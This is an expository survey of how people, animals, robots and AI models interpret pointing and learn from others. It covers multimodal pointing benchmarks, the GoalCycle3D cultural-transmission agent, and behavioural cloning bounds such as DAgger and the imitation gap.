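Giving a model the positions of the hand joints can work better than drawing the gesture. Choi, Miles and colleagues (2026), in *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?*, trained a model to answer questions about videos in which the wearer of smart glasses points at things. An arrow drawn from the fingertip raised the model's accuracy at identifying the object from 68.5% to 70.2%, while feeding in the three-dimensional positions of the hand joints through a small added network raised it to 75.0%. For Liu and colleagues' robot, however, encoded joint positions worked less well than the drawing. One likely reason is the amount of training data. Choi and colleagues had about 18,000 questions and answers from which the model could learn what the new input meant, while Liu and colleagues had 270 demonstrations. The joint positions in GIVE were also two-dimensional.

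### How well large models read pointing

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether models that take images and text can tell what someone is pointing at. *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used simulated and real pictures taken from the pointing person's viewpoint. People answered 95.9% of the questions correctly, while Gemini 3 and GPT-5-series models scored between 59% and 63%. Random guessing on the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions scored 30%.

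The researchers also examined 400 wrong answers by hand. The most common mistakes were choosing an object right next to the finger and ignoring the gesture to choose a more conspicuous object. Povinelli's chimpanzees made the first mistake when they chose the box nearest the experimenter's hand. Training on simulated pictures raised the score of one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 58% to 78% overall and from 58% to 72% on real photographs.

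Results on video were similar. On the 672 test questions that Choi and colleagues wrote, GPT-5 scored 62.6% and the larger Qwen3-VL-32B scored 67.5%.

*Beyond Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to draw a box around the target in pictures of pointing hands. On real photographs, the best existing model drew an acceptable box 70% of the time, and people did so 92% of the time. The small model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 61% when given the hand's position without a description, and 68% when given a description without the hand's position. People did about equally well with either. But the small model scored 57% with only the picture, so many of its correct answers may depend little on the gesture.

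Models do far worse when they have to act on a series of gestures. *Instance-anchored interaction evidence* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on videos of a person pointing at objects and then at the places where they should go. Qwen3-VL-32B's plans put the right objects in the right places for 22.6% of requests, but did so without moving anything else for only 4.6%. The researchers' own system, which tracks all the objects through the video and measures the angles between each object and the person's hands and forearms, reached 42.6% and 16.9% on the same two measures.

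They then drew the tracked objects, hand joints and forearm lines on the large model's video frames, but it still solved only 21.5% of requests. When they gave it a written list of which objects and places the person had probably indicated, and when, it solved 37.4%. Its main difficulty was evidently reading the gestures, and it could plan much better once another program had read them. Both systems had trouble with depth. When a person behind the table points down at a tray, the fingertip can appear over a basket in the image.

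These benchmarks used models such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, and newer ones may do better.

### Data, uncertainty and the option to ask

LEGS-POMDP needed no new training data, because He and colleagues built it from pretrained vision and language models. Someone still has to supply a map and choose the weights and the limits ε₋ and ε₊. GIVE needed 270 demonstrations and about 26 hours of training on four graphics processors for a task with three kinds of food, but its robot learned to grasp an object and hand it over. The LEGS-POMDP planner stops once it has found the target.

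The explicit design also gives the robot a probability it can act on. At 0.87 it might declare the red mug found, and at 0.55 it might move closer and look again. GIVE outputs movements and keeps no probability for each object, so it has no direct way to tell a near tie from a clear case. It can respond to new camera images as it moves, but it doesn't use uncertainty to decide when to look again.

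An explicit probability can still be very inaccurate. Lu, Xiao and Hsu (2026) compared LEGS-POMDP with their own system, *MIGU*, in 100 real scenes. MIGU models pointing in three dimensions, allows for errors in how people judge direction and distance, and gets its candidate objects from GPT-5.6 Sol. Its Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, was 60% lower than that of LEGS-POMDP. MIGU picked the right object 83% of the time, compared with 51% without the language model's judgements and 46% without the pointing. Like LEGS-POMDP, it assumes that the errors in the two signals are independent. Lu and colleagues caution that the language model's confidence scores are not calibrated, so answers scored 0.8 may not be right 80% of the time.

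LEGS-POMDP lets the robot look again but gives it no action for asking a question. MIGU lets the robot ask one yes-or-no question, such as whether the person means the object on the left, if the expected benefit is greater than the penalty for bothering the person. In one trial with several bottles, the two leading candidates had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. MIGU drops very unlikely candidates, which leaves these two at 0.57 and 0.43. Acting at once would succeed 57% of the time, and a question that separates the two bottles would raise this to 100% if the person answers correctly. The robot should therefore ask unless the penalty is more than 43% of the reward for success. In the mug example, where the belief is already 0.87, a question would raise the chance of success by at most 13 percentage points.

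Lu and colleagues tried this on a wheeled humanoid robot, with eight tasks repeated three times each. Allowing the question raised the number of successful plans from 20 out of 24 (83.3%) to 22 (91.7%), which is too small a difference to show how much asking helps.

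## People who follow others without seeing their rewards

People sometimes signal deliberately, as when someone points at a mug for a robot, but they also reveal what they know while pursuing their own goals. A crowd around one market stall suggests that the food there is good, though nobody in the crowd is trying to advertise it. Sometimes an observer can learn from the traces of behaviour without seeing it. In *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger give two examples: a chewed-up pencil suggests that someone was anxious, and an open door suggests that someone left in a hurry.

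In *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable*, Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of learning with an online game. Each player steered a triangle around a rectangular field, looking for an invisible circle that drifted slowly. While inside the circle, a player earned money and saw a halo around their own triangle, which the other players couldn't see. Everyone could see where the others were and how they moved. One player's reward didn't reduce anyone else's, and the researchers told the players this, so they had no reason to mislead each other.

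### What a stop is worth

The triangles moved forward by themselves unless a player held down a key to stop. A player who has found the circle has a reason to stop, and a player who is still searching has a reason to keep going. Suppose that 10% of players are in the circle at any moment, and that players stop 90% of the time inside it and 2% of the time outside. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a player who has stopped is getting a reward is

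P(reward | stop) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.108 ≈ 0.83

Now suppose that players also stop 30% of the time outside the circle, perhaps to rest or to think. The denominator grows to 0.09 + 0.27 = 0.36, and the probability that a stopped player is inside the circle is only 0.25. Players inside the circle behave as before, but a stop is now much weaker evidence because players often stop for other reasons. Hawkins and colleagues assume that players almost never stop without a reward, which makes a stop close to proof of one.

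The evidence also went out of date quickly. The circle was 50 pixels wide and moved at 17 pixels a second, so it left a stationary player behind within three seconds. A follower at full speed could cover about 170 pixels in that time, on a field 480 pixels wide.

Larger groups should help a player who reasons this way. If each other player independently has a 10% chance of being in the circle, a player with one companion has someone to follow 10% of the time, and a player with five has someone to follow 41% of the time.

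### Playing alone and in groups

In Experiment 1, 682 people played for five minutes in groups of one to six. Hawkins and colleagues focused on the second half of each game, after players had got used to the controls. People playing alone scored 0.17 on average, meaning they were in the circle about 17% of the time. People in groups of six averaged 0.23.

The researchers compared these scores with those of simulated players that followed one of four strategies. Independent searchers ignored everyone, chose destinations at random and scored about 0.15 in groups of any size. The second strategy was to head towards the middle of the group, and the third, naive copying, was to go to another player picked at random. Both stayed below 0.2 in groups of up to six, even with the best settings. The fourth strategy, social inference, was to stay put when rewarded, go to a player who seemed to be getting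 a reward, and otherwise explore. It passed 0.2 in groups of only three. Naive copying gains little because, in the example above, a player picked at random is in the circle 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a player who has stopped.

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that only social inference can explain how much people gained from larger groups. But the gap between people's gain and that of the simpler strategies is smaller than it looks, because people playing alone scored slightly higher than the simulated independent searchers. Going from one player to six raised people's scores by about 0.06, while the simpler strategies raised simulated players' scores by up to 0.05. Simulated players that made social inferences without error also did better than people, and matched them only after the researchers added errors.

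Players slowed to about half their usual speed when they found the reward. But an average speed doesn't show how often they stopped outside the circle, and the value of a stop as a signal depends heavily on that.

### Artificial players

Experiment 1 could not show whom people were copying because there was only one circle. A player who clicked to stay inside it also clicked near every other player there.

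In Experiment 2, Hawkins and colleagues put each of 28 people in a field with four artificial players, which let the researchers control both where the reward was and who stopped. The artificial players stopped when they entered a rewarded area, joined certain others that had stopped, and otherwise wandered. They ignored the human player. For most of the one-minute round, the field had no reward. Twice, for about ten seconds, the researchers placed rewarded areas on two of the artificial players, and one of those times they also placed one on the human player.

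People clicked closer to the artificial players that had stopped than to those still moving, but only when they had no reward of their own, so they were choosing both whom to copy and when. The researchers found no significant pattern of this kind in a matching round where the artificial players were invisible, so a habit of clicking in certain parts of the field is an unlikely explanation. They acknowledge that 28 people were too few to test the difference between the two rounds directly.

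### When success looks different

Experiment 3 changed what success looked like. Players had no way to stop, so someone who wanted to stay in a good place had to hold down an arrow key and spin. The score also varied gradually across the field instead of being all or nothing, and random fluctuations made up either 10% or 25% of it. The analysis covered 454 people. (Hawkins and colleagues had run this experiment first, in January 2015, nearly two years before Experiment 1.)

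Scores again rose with group size. The rise seemed weaker with more noise, though the researchers are cautious about this because the low-noise condition had only 116 players. With more noise, players also began to settle at lower scores. Like the 30% of stops outside the circle, this makes a spinning player weaker evidence of a good place, because people will also spin in mediocre ones. Players whom others copied had lower scores in the noisy condition, but the difference was very small.

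### The missing food truck

Stopping is an easy signal to interpret because everyone in the game wants the same thing. But an observer often has to work out what a person wants and believes at the same time. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, studied this with short animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, visit a campus with only two parking spots. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck to look behind a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean truck. Observers conclude that the student wanted Mexican food most and hoped that truck was behind the building, although it appears nowhere in the scene.

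Theory of mind is the ability to explain behaviour by what someone wants, believes and perceives. The Bayesian version treats the student as an agent solving a POMDP, and the observer works backwards from the student's actions. In the notation used for POMDPs above, a single step looks like this:

P(b₀, b₁, R, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, R) P(b₁ | o, b₀) P(o | s) P(b₀, R, s)

Here b₀ is the student's belief before looking, o is what the student sees, b₁ is the belief afterwards, R is how much the student likes each truck, s is the actual situation and a is the action. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the observer's prior over beliefs, tastes and situations. The next factor gives what the student would see in each situation, which depends on the line of sight. The student then updates the belief by Bayes' rule and chooses an action Boltzmann-rationally, with a small penalty for each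 step. Walking past the Korean truck makes sense only if the student likes another truck better and thinks it may be behind the building. Turning back rules out the Lebanese truck as the favourite.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested the model more fully. In their first experiment, 16 people watched such animations and rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had expected to find behind the building. The researchers analysed 73 scenarios. (The design and the make-up of the group match the 2011 study, so the ratings are probably the same ones and not a replication.)

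In the second experiment, 176 people had to work out where three food carts were solely from the path of someone who was only trying to get lunch. Participants knew that the person preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A and B might be closed. In one scenario, the person sees the cart to the north, walks on until the western one comes into view, and returns north to eat without checking the east. If A were open in the north, the person would have eaten there immediately. If A could still have been in the east, the person would have gone to look. So A must be in the west and closed, B is in the north, and C is in the east. Most participants and the model reached this answer.

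Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements.

| Model | What the student likes | What the student believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The person already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking has no cost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
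| Cues from movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The last model does not represent minds. It links movement towards a place directly to people's answers, using weights the researchers fitted to those answers. It predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, although most of its predictions fell into two clusters. It did much worse on the other two measures, and it needed 48 new weights for the second experiment. For likes, the full model distinguished well between seven broad types of scenario, but its predictions for individual scenarios added nothing beyond that.

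These are small worlds with few possible desires and beliefs, a limitation that *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* also notes. The method also depends on the person acting sensibly, and observers may see purposes that aren't there. In *Can You See How I Learn?* (2025), Hilpert, Hou and colleagues showed nine people a simulated agent learning to cross a frozen lake by trial and error. One inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward function did not include safety. The interviewers had asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", which may have encouraged such answers.

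### Inference or a learned cue

The simulations in Experiment 1 left out an obvious alternative to social inference, the rule "copy those who stop". A player following this rule would go to the same places as one using inference, so the group scores cannot distinguish the two. Hawkins and colleagues argue that nobody would start an unfamiliar game with a rule so specific to it. The spinning players support this argument, since "copy those who stop" would be useless with them. But a player could also have learned during the six-minute game that going to spinning players leads to rewards.

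Experiment 2 is better evidence that people did not learn to follow stopped players during the game. They practised alone and then spent only one minute with the artificial players, so they had almost no chance to learn from reward that following a stopped player helps. They could still have applied a more general rule from everyday life, such as "people linger where there is something good".

People can learn from reward whom to follow. In *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025) had people choose repeatedly between coloured squares while seeing what others had chosen. For some participants the majority's choice usually paid best, and for the rest the minority's did. The researchers then introduced new colours that paid equally well. On their first choice between these, 92% of the first group followed the majority,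 compared with 30% of the second. The experience also affected a different task, in which participants estimated the number of items and could revise their answer after seeing someone else's.

Their model gives every feature of an option a weight and adds up the results:

Q(a) = s_colour w_colour + s_others w_others

The s values are features of the option, such as the share of other people who chose it, and each reward or disappointment adjusts the weights w. "Has stopped" could be another feature. Across six experiments with 1,941 people, this model beat fixed rules and a model in which other people's choices act as a small reward. But Schultner and colleagues did not compare it with a model that reasons about what the others know. Someone who concludes that the majority is badly informed will also go against it, just as four-year-olds avoided the cup that a known liar pointed to.

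A learner can end up with an expert's knowledge without inferring anything about the expert's mind. In simulations by Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026, *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*), some learners simply raised the value of any action they saw an expert take. This also changed which places they visited and learned about, so they came to value actions much as the expert did.

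Reward learning less easily explains how people choose between two strangers after seeing very little of them. In the first experiment of *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, participants watched one simulated agent go for yellow gems and another for purple ones, twice each. They then saw which of two paths each agent took and had to choose a path themselves, without seeing which gem lay at the end of each. In 126 of 144 cases they followed the agent that shared their preference. *Learning from other minds* argues more generally that people can draw flexible inferences from a single observation, which models of reward-predicting cues fail to capture. Still, following whoever shares one's preference is a fairly simple rule.

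*Inferring behavior from partial social information plays little* describes four experiments in which people searched a grid for rewards with partial information about someone else's search. They could sometimes infer what the other person had done, but this had limited benefit, and in many conditions it had none.

To distinguish inference from reliance on a learned cue, an experimenter could change what a stop means before players can learn the new meaning from reward. For example, players could be told that some of the others cannot see their own halo. Players who infer should immediately give less weight to those players' stops, while players relying on the cue would follow them as readily as anyone else. A stronger test would use a circle that rewards only players who keep moving. People would practise alone, then see some players standing still and others circling. Those who infer should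 join the circling players, while those who copy stops should join the players standing still. Their first choice would be the most informative, because after a few rewards someone who had merely learned a new cue would also join the circling players.

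## A simulated agent that learns a route from an expert

People who play a game like the one with the triangles already have years of practice at following others, so the experimenter cannot tell how they first learned to do it. A simulated agent can start without that practice. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an agent rewarded only for its own success would come to learn from an expert.

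The DeepMind team built a simulated world called GoalCycle3D, a square field 16 to 37 metres across with bumpy ground, obstacles and several coloured spheres. The agent earns points by repeatedly visiting the spheres in a particular cyclic order, but nothing in the landscape shows the order.

### The hidden order

Entering the next sphere in the order earns 1 point, and entering a wrong one loses 1 point. The first sphere always earns a point, and after a mistake the agent carries on as if the wrong sphere had been its first. The order pays equally well in either direction. With n spheres there are (n − 1)! cyclic orders, two of which pay, so a random guess is right with probability

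2 / (n − 1)!

This is 1/3 for four spheres, 1/12 for five and 1/60 for six.

The expert is a scripted bot that knows the order and follows it repeatedly. The agent has a simulated laser scanner, which gives the type and distance of the nearest object in each direction, and the colour if that object is a sphere. The agent can therefore see where the expert goes, but not the expert's score or the commands that move it. The expert's movements don't affect the agent's score.

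### Training and then learning within an episode

During training the agent learns how to learn from an expert, and during each episode it learns a particular order. In training, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network over many worlds. The main training run took more than 300 hours, or about 1.2 billion steps, in episodes of 1,800 steps. The researchers then fixed the weights and put the agent in worlds it had never encountered. There, the network can store what it learns about the new order only in its memory, a pattern of activity that it carries from one step to the next.

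Even after training, the network's inputs at each step include the reward from the previous step, so the agent has information about whether the sphere it just entered was correct. It could in principle find the order by trial and error, so a high score alone is not evidence that it learned anything from the expert.

### The cultural transmission metric

To separate the two, the researchers compare the agent's scores with and without the expert:

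CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ (A_half − A_solo) / E

E is the expert's score. A_full, A_half and A_solo are the agent's scores when the expert stays for the whole episode, disappears halfway, and is absent throughout, respectively. If the expert scores 20, an agent that follows perfectly but can't find the route on its own has an A_full of 20, an A_half of 10 and an A_solo of 0, which gives a CT of 0.75. If the agent also remembers the order after the expert disappears, its A_half rises to 20 and its CT to 1.

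Very different agents can have the same CT. An agent that finds the order by itself and scores 20 every time has a CT of 0, and so does an agent that never scores. An agent that scores 15 with the expert there throughout, 15 when the expert leaves halfway and 0 alone has a CT of 0.75, the same as the perfect follower, although it clearly remembers something.

### How the agent came to follow and remember

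In a small, flat world with four spheres, the agent's CT first rose to 0.75 as it learned to follow the expert, then approached 1 as it learned to remember the order. CT then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. By then the agent had learned to find the right order by trying different ones and using the rewards. It did better than the expert because the expert always went through the centre of each sphere, while the agent only had to touch the edge.

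Agents trained without an expert never reached that stage. In similar worlds with five spheres, they learned to avoid the spheres. The scoring helps explain this. Once two correct spheres have fixed the direction, only one of the other four is right, so a random choice loses half a point on average. An expert leads the agent to enough correct spheres for it to learn that they are worth visiting.

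To keep the agent learning from the expert, the researchers made the worlds harder as it improved. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, controls seven settings, including the size of the field, the density of obstacles and the bot's speed. A setting's range widens if the CT at its edge rises above 0.85 and narrows if that CT falls below 0.75.

The best agent had three aids besides the expert. Its network had a memory, the expert appeared and disappeared at random during each training episode, and the agent had the extra training task of predicting the expert's position relative to its own. A sensor, needed only during training, supplied the correct positions.

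In a revised account of the same work, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) describe what happened when they left out each ingredient. They trained every version ten times from different random starting points.

| What they left out | Result |
|---|---|
| The expert | Score of 0; the agent avoids the spheres |
| Memory | Score of 0 |
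| The task of predicting the expert's position | Score of 0; the agent acts as if alone |
| The expert's disappearances | The agent follows well but fails once the expert has gone |
| The gradual increase in difficulty, with easy and hard worlds mixed from the start | About half the CT in complex worlds |
| The gradual increase in difficulty, with only the hardest worlds | The agent hardly learns |

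The version without disappearances closely resembles an earlier method. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) introduced the original GoalCycle, which was a flat grid. Its agents learned from experts and did better in unfamiliar worlds than agents trained alone, but they could not recall a demonstration later in the same episode. An agent gains nothing by remembering the route if it always has an expert to follow.

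The 2022 paper presents the ability as learnable from reward alone, given suitable biases. The prediction task is a large bias, however, because it is supervised learning about the expert's position, and the agent scored nothing without it. The agent learned from reward how to use the expert's position, but the network represented that position only because of the prediction task. Bhoopchand and colleagues accept that a simpler world or a stronger learning algorithm might make the task unnecessary.

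### Recall, new worlds and human experts

To test recall, the researchers ran episodes of ten 900-step trials and removed the expert after the first trial. The agent kept scoring well for several more trials, even though its training episodes had lasted only as long as two trials. The version trained with an expert that never disappeared failed as soon as the expert left.

The best agent trained only on games with five spheres, and it could remember any order of five when the field was flat and empty. It also remembered orders of four spheres, and of six if the route did not cross itself. When a six-sphere route did cross itself, the agent still followed the expert perfectly but remembered less. Its memory also failed when the ground and the obstacles were both well beyond anything in training. When the researchers added random noise to the expert's movements, the agent could still learn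 and recall the route with up to 30% noise and follow the expert with up to 50%.

The agent also learned from human demonstrations, reaching a CT of 0.85 in empty worlds with four spheres. These demonstrations were replays of routes that one member of the research team had recorded, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent would cope with people in general, or with a person who reacted to it.

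The strongest evidence that the agent learns from the expert is its direction of travel. Both directions earn the same points, so an agent that had worked out the order from its own rewards would match the expert's direction only about half the time. In 1,000 trials, the agent went in the expert's direction in every cycle it completed correctly.

It is less clear whether the agent remembers the order in which to visit the spheres, which is the hidden task structure, or only a path across the ground. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres when the expert leaves but keeping their order the same. An agent that knows the order would go to the new positions, while one that knows only the path would go to the old ones.

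### Following an expert that goes wrong

Bhoopchand and colleagues also had the expert switch to a wrong route halfway through an episode, and the agent kept following the expert. In another test, the expert took a wrong route from the start and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating it alone. The researchers illustrate each case with a single episode and don't report how often it happens.

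The agent lost points for these mistakes, and its network received the losses as input, so it wasn't earning points that made the agent repeat the route. The researchers found one unit in the network that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere. In the episodes they examined, losing a point weakened this response when the agent was alone, but not when the expert was present.

The experts in training were nearly perfect, so the agent's teacher model in effect assigned almost no probability to an expert being wrong. The researchers propose training with a mixture of experts, including careless ones and ones with different goals, so that the agent learns whom to follow and when to explore on its own.

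### Why the order has to be hidden

Bhoopchand and colleagues also argue that training with reward could not produce an agent that learns from an expert in a fully observed, tabular world, where the agent stores a separate value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. A neural network, by contrast, has to treat similar states alike. They assume that the expert's behaviour does not affect the agent's rewards, which is true in GoalCycle3D.

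The agent can learn from reward to use the expert only if, in some states, using the expert earns more reward than ignoring it. But in a fully observed world, the agent already observes everything that determines the reward, such as the correct order and the spheres visited so far. If two states differ only in what the expert is doing, each action has the same value in both. The best action therefore never has to depend on the expert, so the agent gains no extra reward by watching it.

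This changes when the order is hidden. With four spheres, A, B, C and D, there are three possible orders if direction is ignored: A-B-C-D, A-B-D-C and A-C-B-D. Suppose the agent has entered A and then B, and both earned a point. That rules out the last order and leaves the other two equally likely. Going to C then earns or loses 1 point with equal probability, so it is worth 0 on average. If the agent has seen the expert go from A to B to C, going to C is worth 1. The value of going to C therefore depends on what the expert did, so the agent can learn from reward to watch the expert. If the correct order were visible, going to C would be worth 1 or −1 regardless of what the expert did.

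The argument proves only that watching the expert would bring no extra reward. An agent in a fully observed world might still copy an expert when two actions are equally good, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise. The paper points out that GoalCycle3D also departs from the assumptions because its agent uses a neural network instead of a table. The network may learn "go where the expert goes" more easily than a rule that links every possible order to the right movements, so an expert might be useful even if nothing were hidden.

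*Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Borsa, Munos and colleagues, 2017) had already compared visible and hidden goals. The agent moved around two rooms with a goal in one of eight corners and earned reward only for reaching it. A teacher that knew the right corner walked straight there. When the agent could see the goal, the teacher made no difference to how well or how fast it learned. When the goal was hidden, agents that could see the teacher learned to reach it in fewer steps than agents on their own. They did this without an extra task of predicting the teacher's position, which supports the idea that agents in simpler worlds may not need one.

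The trained agent could follow the teacher through a new nine-room maze to goals it had never seen. Without the teacher, it went only to goals already in view and otherwise waited in its starting room. Borsa and colleagues then hid the teacher more and more often during training, until the agent could manage the maze alone. By then its weights held what it needed to know about that maze. The GoalCycle3D agent, by contrast, can remember a new order from a single demonstration while its weights stay fixed.

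### Experts in a fully observed world

An expert can still be useful in a fully observed tabular world while the agent is learning how that world works. Price and Boutilier (2003), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, designed a learner that knows its own reward function but not what its actions do. It watches a mentor move from state to state, without seeing which actions the mentor takes, and calculates the value of each state as

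V(s) = R(s) + γ max { max_a Σ P(t | s, a) V(t), Σ P_m(t | s) V(t) }

γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards, and the sums run over the possible next states t. P is the learner's estimate of what its own actions do, and P_m is its estimate of where the mentor goes from s. The second sum is the value of doing whatever the mentor does in s, judged by the learner's own rewards, so the mentor need not share the learner's goals.

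Once the learner knows exactly what its actions do, the second sum is redundant, because the learner could take the mentor's action itself. Early on, though, the second sum can give a much better estimate, because the learner has to spread its attempts over all the actions available in a state, while a mentor with a fixed policy takes the same action on every visit. The learner compares how reliable the two estimates are, so a few chance observations of the mentor do not mislead it for long.

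This is consistent with the argument about tabular worlds. Price and Boutilier built the use of the mentor into the learning algorithm, whereas Bhoopchand and colleagues asked whether an agent would learn from reward to use the mentor.

Keßler and colleagues also built copying into their simulated learners, some of which tended to step towards the expert's position for the first ten of 20 episodes on the same map. How well these learners did after the expert left depended on what else they had learned. Those that had learned only the values of actions did worse than similar learners that had never had an expert. Those that had also learned how moves connect one place to another kept improving and overtook the learners that had raised the value of the expert's actions.

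### A test in a larger game

Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, looked for the same ability in Multi-Agent Craftax, a game modelled on Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools, fight off monsters and earn a point for each of 22 achievements. The CT was −0.056 for agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and −0.010 for agents with an extra prediction task like that of Ndousse and colleagues. Both values are within the margin of error of zero, and Ye and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not let agents learn from experts in this game.

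The test could hardly have detected learning from the expert, because the expert averaged 15.84 achievements and agents that could not see it averaged 15.44. Even an agent that matched the expert exactly in both conditions would have had a CT of only 0.025, well within the margin of error of about 0.08. Ye and colleagues also trained a separate agent for each condition, while the original metric compares the scores of a single trained agent.

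The expert may also have had little to reveal. The steps for making each tool are the same in every game, so an agent can learn them in training without watching anyone. In games where all the agents were learning from scratch, they did benefit from using one another's crafting tables, which saved them materials but did not require them to watch how anyone made a table. More than 90% of the tables they used had been built by another agent.

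## Copying actions: cars and robot arms taught by demonstration

The agent in GoalCycle3D needs an expert present whenever it faces a new route. With most robots that learn from people, however, someone demonstrates a task many times, a neural network learns to produce the same actions, and the robot then does the task alone.

An early example was ALVINN, a network described by Dean Pomerleau in 1988 that learned to steer a van from human demonstrations. Its main difficulty was that good drivers hardly ever stray from the road, so the demonstrations showed the network almost nothing about how to get back after straying a little.

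### How small errors grow

ALVINN's method was behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the objective in essentially this form:

π̂ = argmin over π of E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d(π*)

Here π* is the teacher's policy, d(π*) is the distribution of states the teacher visits, and ℓ is a loss, for example 1 where the policy's action differs from the teacher's and 0 where it matches. The clone π̂ is the policy with the smallest average loss. The formula contains no reward or goal. It also averages the loss only over the teacher's states, but when the clone drives, it reaches states through its own actions.

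Suppose the task lasts H steps, each step can cost at most 1, and the clone picks a wrong action in a fraction ε of the teacher's states. The chance that it departs from the teacher at some point is at most Hε. After that it may be somewhere no demonstration covered, and at worst it pays 1 on every remaining step, which adds up to at most H. Multiplying the two gives the classic bound

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + H²ε

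where J is the expected total cost. For a drive of 1,000 steps with one error in 10,000, the extra cost can be as high as 100. For a drive twice as long it can be 400.

Errors do compound this badly in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor guesses each item in a sequence from the one before it. If the predictor errs 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous item, it should make one mistake in 100 items. When it must use its own last prediction instead, the example's formula gives about 29 mistakes, because one wrong item leads to more until another error happens to cancel it.

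### Asking the teacher about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing examples. The first clone trains on the teacher's demonstrations. Then the clone drives, and the teacher gives the right action for each state it reached. A new clone trains on these answers and the old data, and the cycle repeats. If one clone drifts to the roadside, the next one has examples of steering back from there.

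Apart from a constant, the bound becomes

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uHε_N

where ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy over the states that the clones visited in N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. With a u of 5 and the same error rate as before, the extra term for the 1,000-step drive falls from 100 to 0.5. The error rate may well be higher, though, because the clones get into awkward places. And if a single mistake is beyond repair, as at the edge of a cliff, u can be as large as H, and the bound again grows with the square of H.

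DAgger also demands a lot of the teacher. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) point out that a driver who labels the clone's states has no control over the car, and so tends to respond late and then overcorrect. Their method lets the driver take over when the car is in trouble and hand back control afterwards. The learner treats an intervention as evidence that the car was in a bad state, and a stretch without one as evidence that its driving was good enough. It learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of human control.

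The performance gap between a plain copier and its teacher may not have to grow with the square of the task's length, H. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied clones trained on the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the teacher's action. Their analysis treats each whole demonstration as one unit. With n demonstrations and a set Π of candidate policies, the chance that the clone departs from the teacher anywhere in the task is at most about log|Π|/n, however long the task is. A departure adds at most H to the gap, so the gap is of the order of H log|Π|/n, compared with H² log|Π|/n in the older analysis. A task twice as long then needs twice as many demonstrations to keep the gap the same, rather than four times as many.

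This holds only if the teacher always acts the same way in the same state, one of the candidate policies matches the teacher exactly, and the clone uses one policy throughout, not a separate one for each step. Foster and colleagues prove that DAgger-style questions cannot improve on this rate without further assumptions about the candidate policies. If the teacher's choices vary at random, the squared dependence can return. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with total reward scaled to the same range, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the task's length. They still think cloning is probably unstable in practice and that asking the teacher helps, and they consider existing theory too coarse to explain when.

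### When the teacher sees more than the learner

No candidate policy can match the teacher if the teacher acts on something the learner cannot see. Suppose a prize worth 1 lies behind one of two doors, chosen at random each time. The teacher can see the prize and opens that door. The learner can't see it, but can peek behind a door for a penalty of 0.1.

In the demonstrations, the teacher opens each door half the time and never peeks, because it already knows where the prize is. A perfect clone therefore opens a door at random and earns 0.5 on average, while a learner that peeked first would earn 0.9. More demonstrations would only bring the clone closer to choosing each door half the time. DAgger would not help either, because the teacher would still name the door with the prize when asked what to do in front of two closed doors.

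Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call this mismatch between the teacher's policy and the clone's the imitation gap. They prove that the best possible clone follows

π̂(a | o) = E[π*(a | s) | o]

where o is what the learner observes. The clone gives each action the teacher's probability, averaged over all the states that look the same to the learner. With the two doors, that is 1/2 for left, 1/2 for right and 0 for peeking.

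The clone acts after the teacher has gone, when the prize may have moved. An animal in the object-choice task doesn't have this problem, because the experimenter points in the same round that the animal chooses.

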